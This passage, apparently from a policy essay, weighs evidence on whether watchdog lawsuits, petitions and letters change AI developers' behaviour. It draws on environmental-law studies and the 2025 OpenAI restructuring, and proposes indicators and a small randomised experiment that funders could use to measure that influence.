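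In practice the problem is worse, because watchdogs pick companies that have just done something alarming. Journalists and officials are also pursuing these companies, which have the most room to improve. The other developers are also a poor comparison group. If AI companies respond to a lawsuit against a rival as Chen and colleagues found polluters do, a successful case could improve the behaviour of all five developers and so appear to have had no effect.

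OpenAI's restructuring shows how many explanations can fit one outcome. In May 2025 the company dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control, and in October it accepted further terms from two attorneys general. At least six pressures came first:

| Pressure | When it began | Records that would show its influence |
|---|---|---|
| Review by Delaware's attorney general | October 2024 | What her office had demanded before the petitioners wrote |
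| Elon Musk's lawsuit | 2024, with a partly encouraging ruling in March 2025 | Board papers on the risk of losing at trial |
| The $97.4 billion bid led by Musk | February 2025 | Valuations of the nonprofit's stake from before and after the bid |
| SoftBank's investment, part of which depended on the restructuring | Spring 2025 | Messages about what OpenAI would concede to finish on time |
| The coalition's petition to California | 9 April 2025 | Notes by the attorney general's staff, and drafts that adopt its demands |
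| The letter from former employees and experts | Late April 2025 | The same, for demands that only the letter made |

OpenAI attributed the May decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. It didn't name the leaders, and it had an obvious reason not to credit Musk. The coalition sent its petition 26 days before the announcement, so the petition could have changed the decision or arrived too late to affect it.

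Comparing OpenAI's May plan with the October terms would help show whether the letter writers had an influence. They wrote again on 12 May, and they have a stronger claim to have influenced any term in the final agreement that they requested then and that the plan had lacked. But the attorneys general were negotiating throughout and could have thought of the same term themselves.

A single internal document could be stronger evidence than any of this. Suppose an observer sees a 30% chance that the petition made a difference, then finds a memo in which an official quotes the petition while proposing a new term. If the observer thinks such a memo is five times as likely to exist if the petition mattered as if it didn't, the odds rise from 3:7 to 15:7, or a probability of about 68%. Investigation files are usually exempt from California records requests, so interviews with former officials may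 be the best source.

### Harmful effects

Outside monitoring can also do damage, because a group that loses a badly chosen case can make the law worse for later plaintiffs. In environmental law, for example, the Supreme Court used *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), a case brought by a conservation group, to tighten the rules on standing. *Organized Interests in Private Enforcement* (Gardner, 2025) describes how larger groups adapted, for instance by buying a member a plane ticket to the place at risk, while small ones struggled. Nobody knows how often this kind of damage happens, or whether another plaintiff would have lost the same point later. For AI, the risk is still hypothetical, because neither Tamlyn Hunt's suit nor the one to freeze frontier AI has produced a ruling that binds other judges.

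Companies might also publish less if outsiders use their words against them. The best available evidence suggests the opposite. Chen and colleagues found that companies disclosed more about pollution after a lawsuit against another company in their industry. But polluters already had to report their releases, whereas AI developers choose much of what goes into a safety framework. OpenAI left the disputed rule out of its legal framework three months after the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation. The allegation may have been the reason, but SB 53 had already given every developer a reason to promise less. Outside scrutiny could also explain falling transparency scores, but so could developers' desire to hide their methods from competitors.

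The evidence is firmer that groups put their effort where they can win. Gardner studied the letters that people must send before suing under the Clean Water Act. An increase in the number of environmental groups in a state from 81 to 1,094 raised the yearly chance of such a letter in a given county from about 3.8% to 5.5%. States with some of the worst water pollution, such as Indiana and Louisiana, had relatively few letters. Experienced groups were more likely to sue after sending a letter in places with liberal courts and where the government had already penalised polluters, but people who had sent only one letter showed no such pattern.

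Groups filled some gaps by sending more letters where officials had found fewer violations. But letters cost little to send, and only about a third led to a lawsuit. Legal fees may further distort groups' priorities. National Law Review's *A Cottage Industry* (2026) argues that a few groups and law firms have turned California stormwater suits into a recurring business funded by fee awards. This argument is about motives, and suits brought for the fees can still stop pollution.

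Cohen made a similar argument about disclosure. In his example, a company emits very little of a cancer-causing chemical and a lot of one that damages the ozone layer. If a new disclosure programme highlights carcinogens, the company might cut the first and delay voluntary cuts to the second, whether or not that is better for society. Baker and colleagues looked for one such trade-off among water suppliers, because the chemicals that kill bacteria in water can leave by-products that may cause cancer. They found no sign that suppliers had reduced one kind of violation by increasing the other.

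The argument seems stronger for AI, because a grieving parent has standing to sue, while a person worried about a future catastrophe usually doesn't. But it remains untested, since nobody appears to have counted how watchdogs divide their time between present harms and future risks.

### What a funder could track

A funder can't wait ten years for a study, but it can ask a group to start keeping records before the project begins. The records should also cover developers that the group doesn't plan to criticise, because those developers are the only comparison group the funder would have, though an imperfect one.

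| Indicator | What to record at the start | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Promises that an outsider can test | The number in each developer's current framework | A company can add many trivial ones |
| Days between a model's release and its safety report | The figure for each developer's last few models | A prompt report can be empty |
| Companies' responses to complaints | Which past complaints led to a correction, a denial or silence | A company may have planned the correction already |
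| Use by officials and judges | Any document that already cites the group | They may cite work that changed nothing |
| Accuracy | Past accusations that later evidence confirmed or disproved | A timid group can score perfectly |
| Staff hours by type of danger | The group's own ranking of dangers, with hours spent on each | Staff may relabel work to match the ranking |

The last indicator would show whether a group is increasingly choosing issues because it can sue over them. Before each campaign, the group should also write down what it expects the company to do if nobody intervenes. Without that prediction, it will be tempted to claim credit for any change that follows.

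Funders could pay for a small experiment that compares individual lapses instead of companies. Suppose a group finds 60 minor lapses, such as missing dates and overdue documents. It writes to the companies about 30 of them, chosen at random, and waits 90 days before raising the others. If by then the companies have fixed 18 of the first 30 and nine of the rest, luck is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce a gap that large less than one time in twenty.

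The calculation treats the lapses as independent, which isn't quite right when one legal department handles many of them. A company that receives one letter might also correct all its lapses at once, which would hide the effect. The method suits only trivial lapses, because a group that finds a dangerous one should report it immediately.
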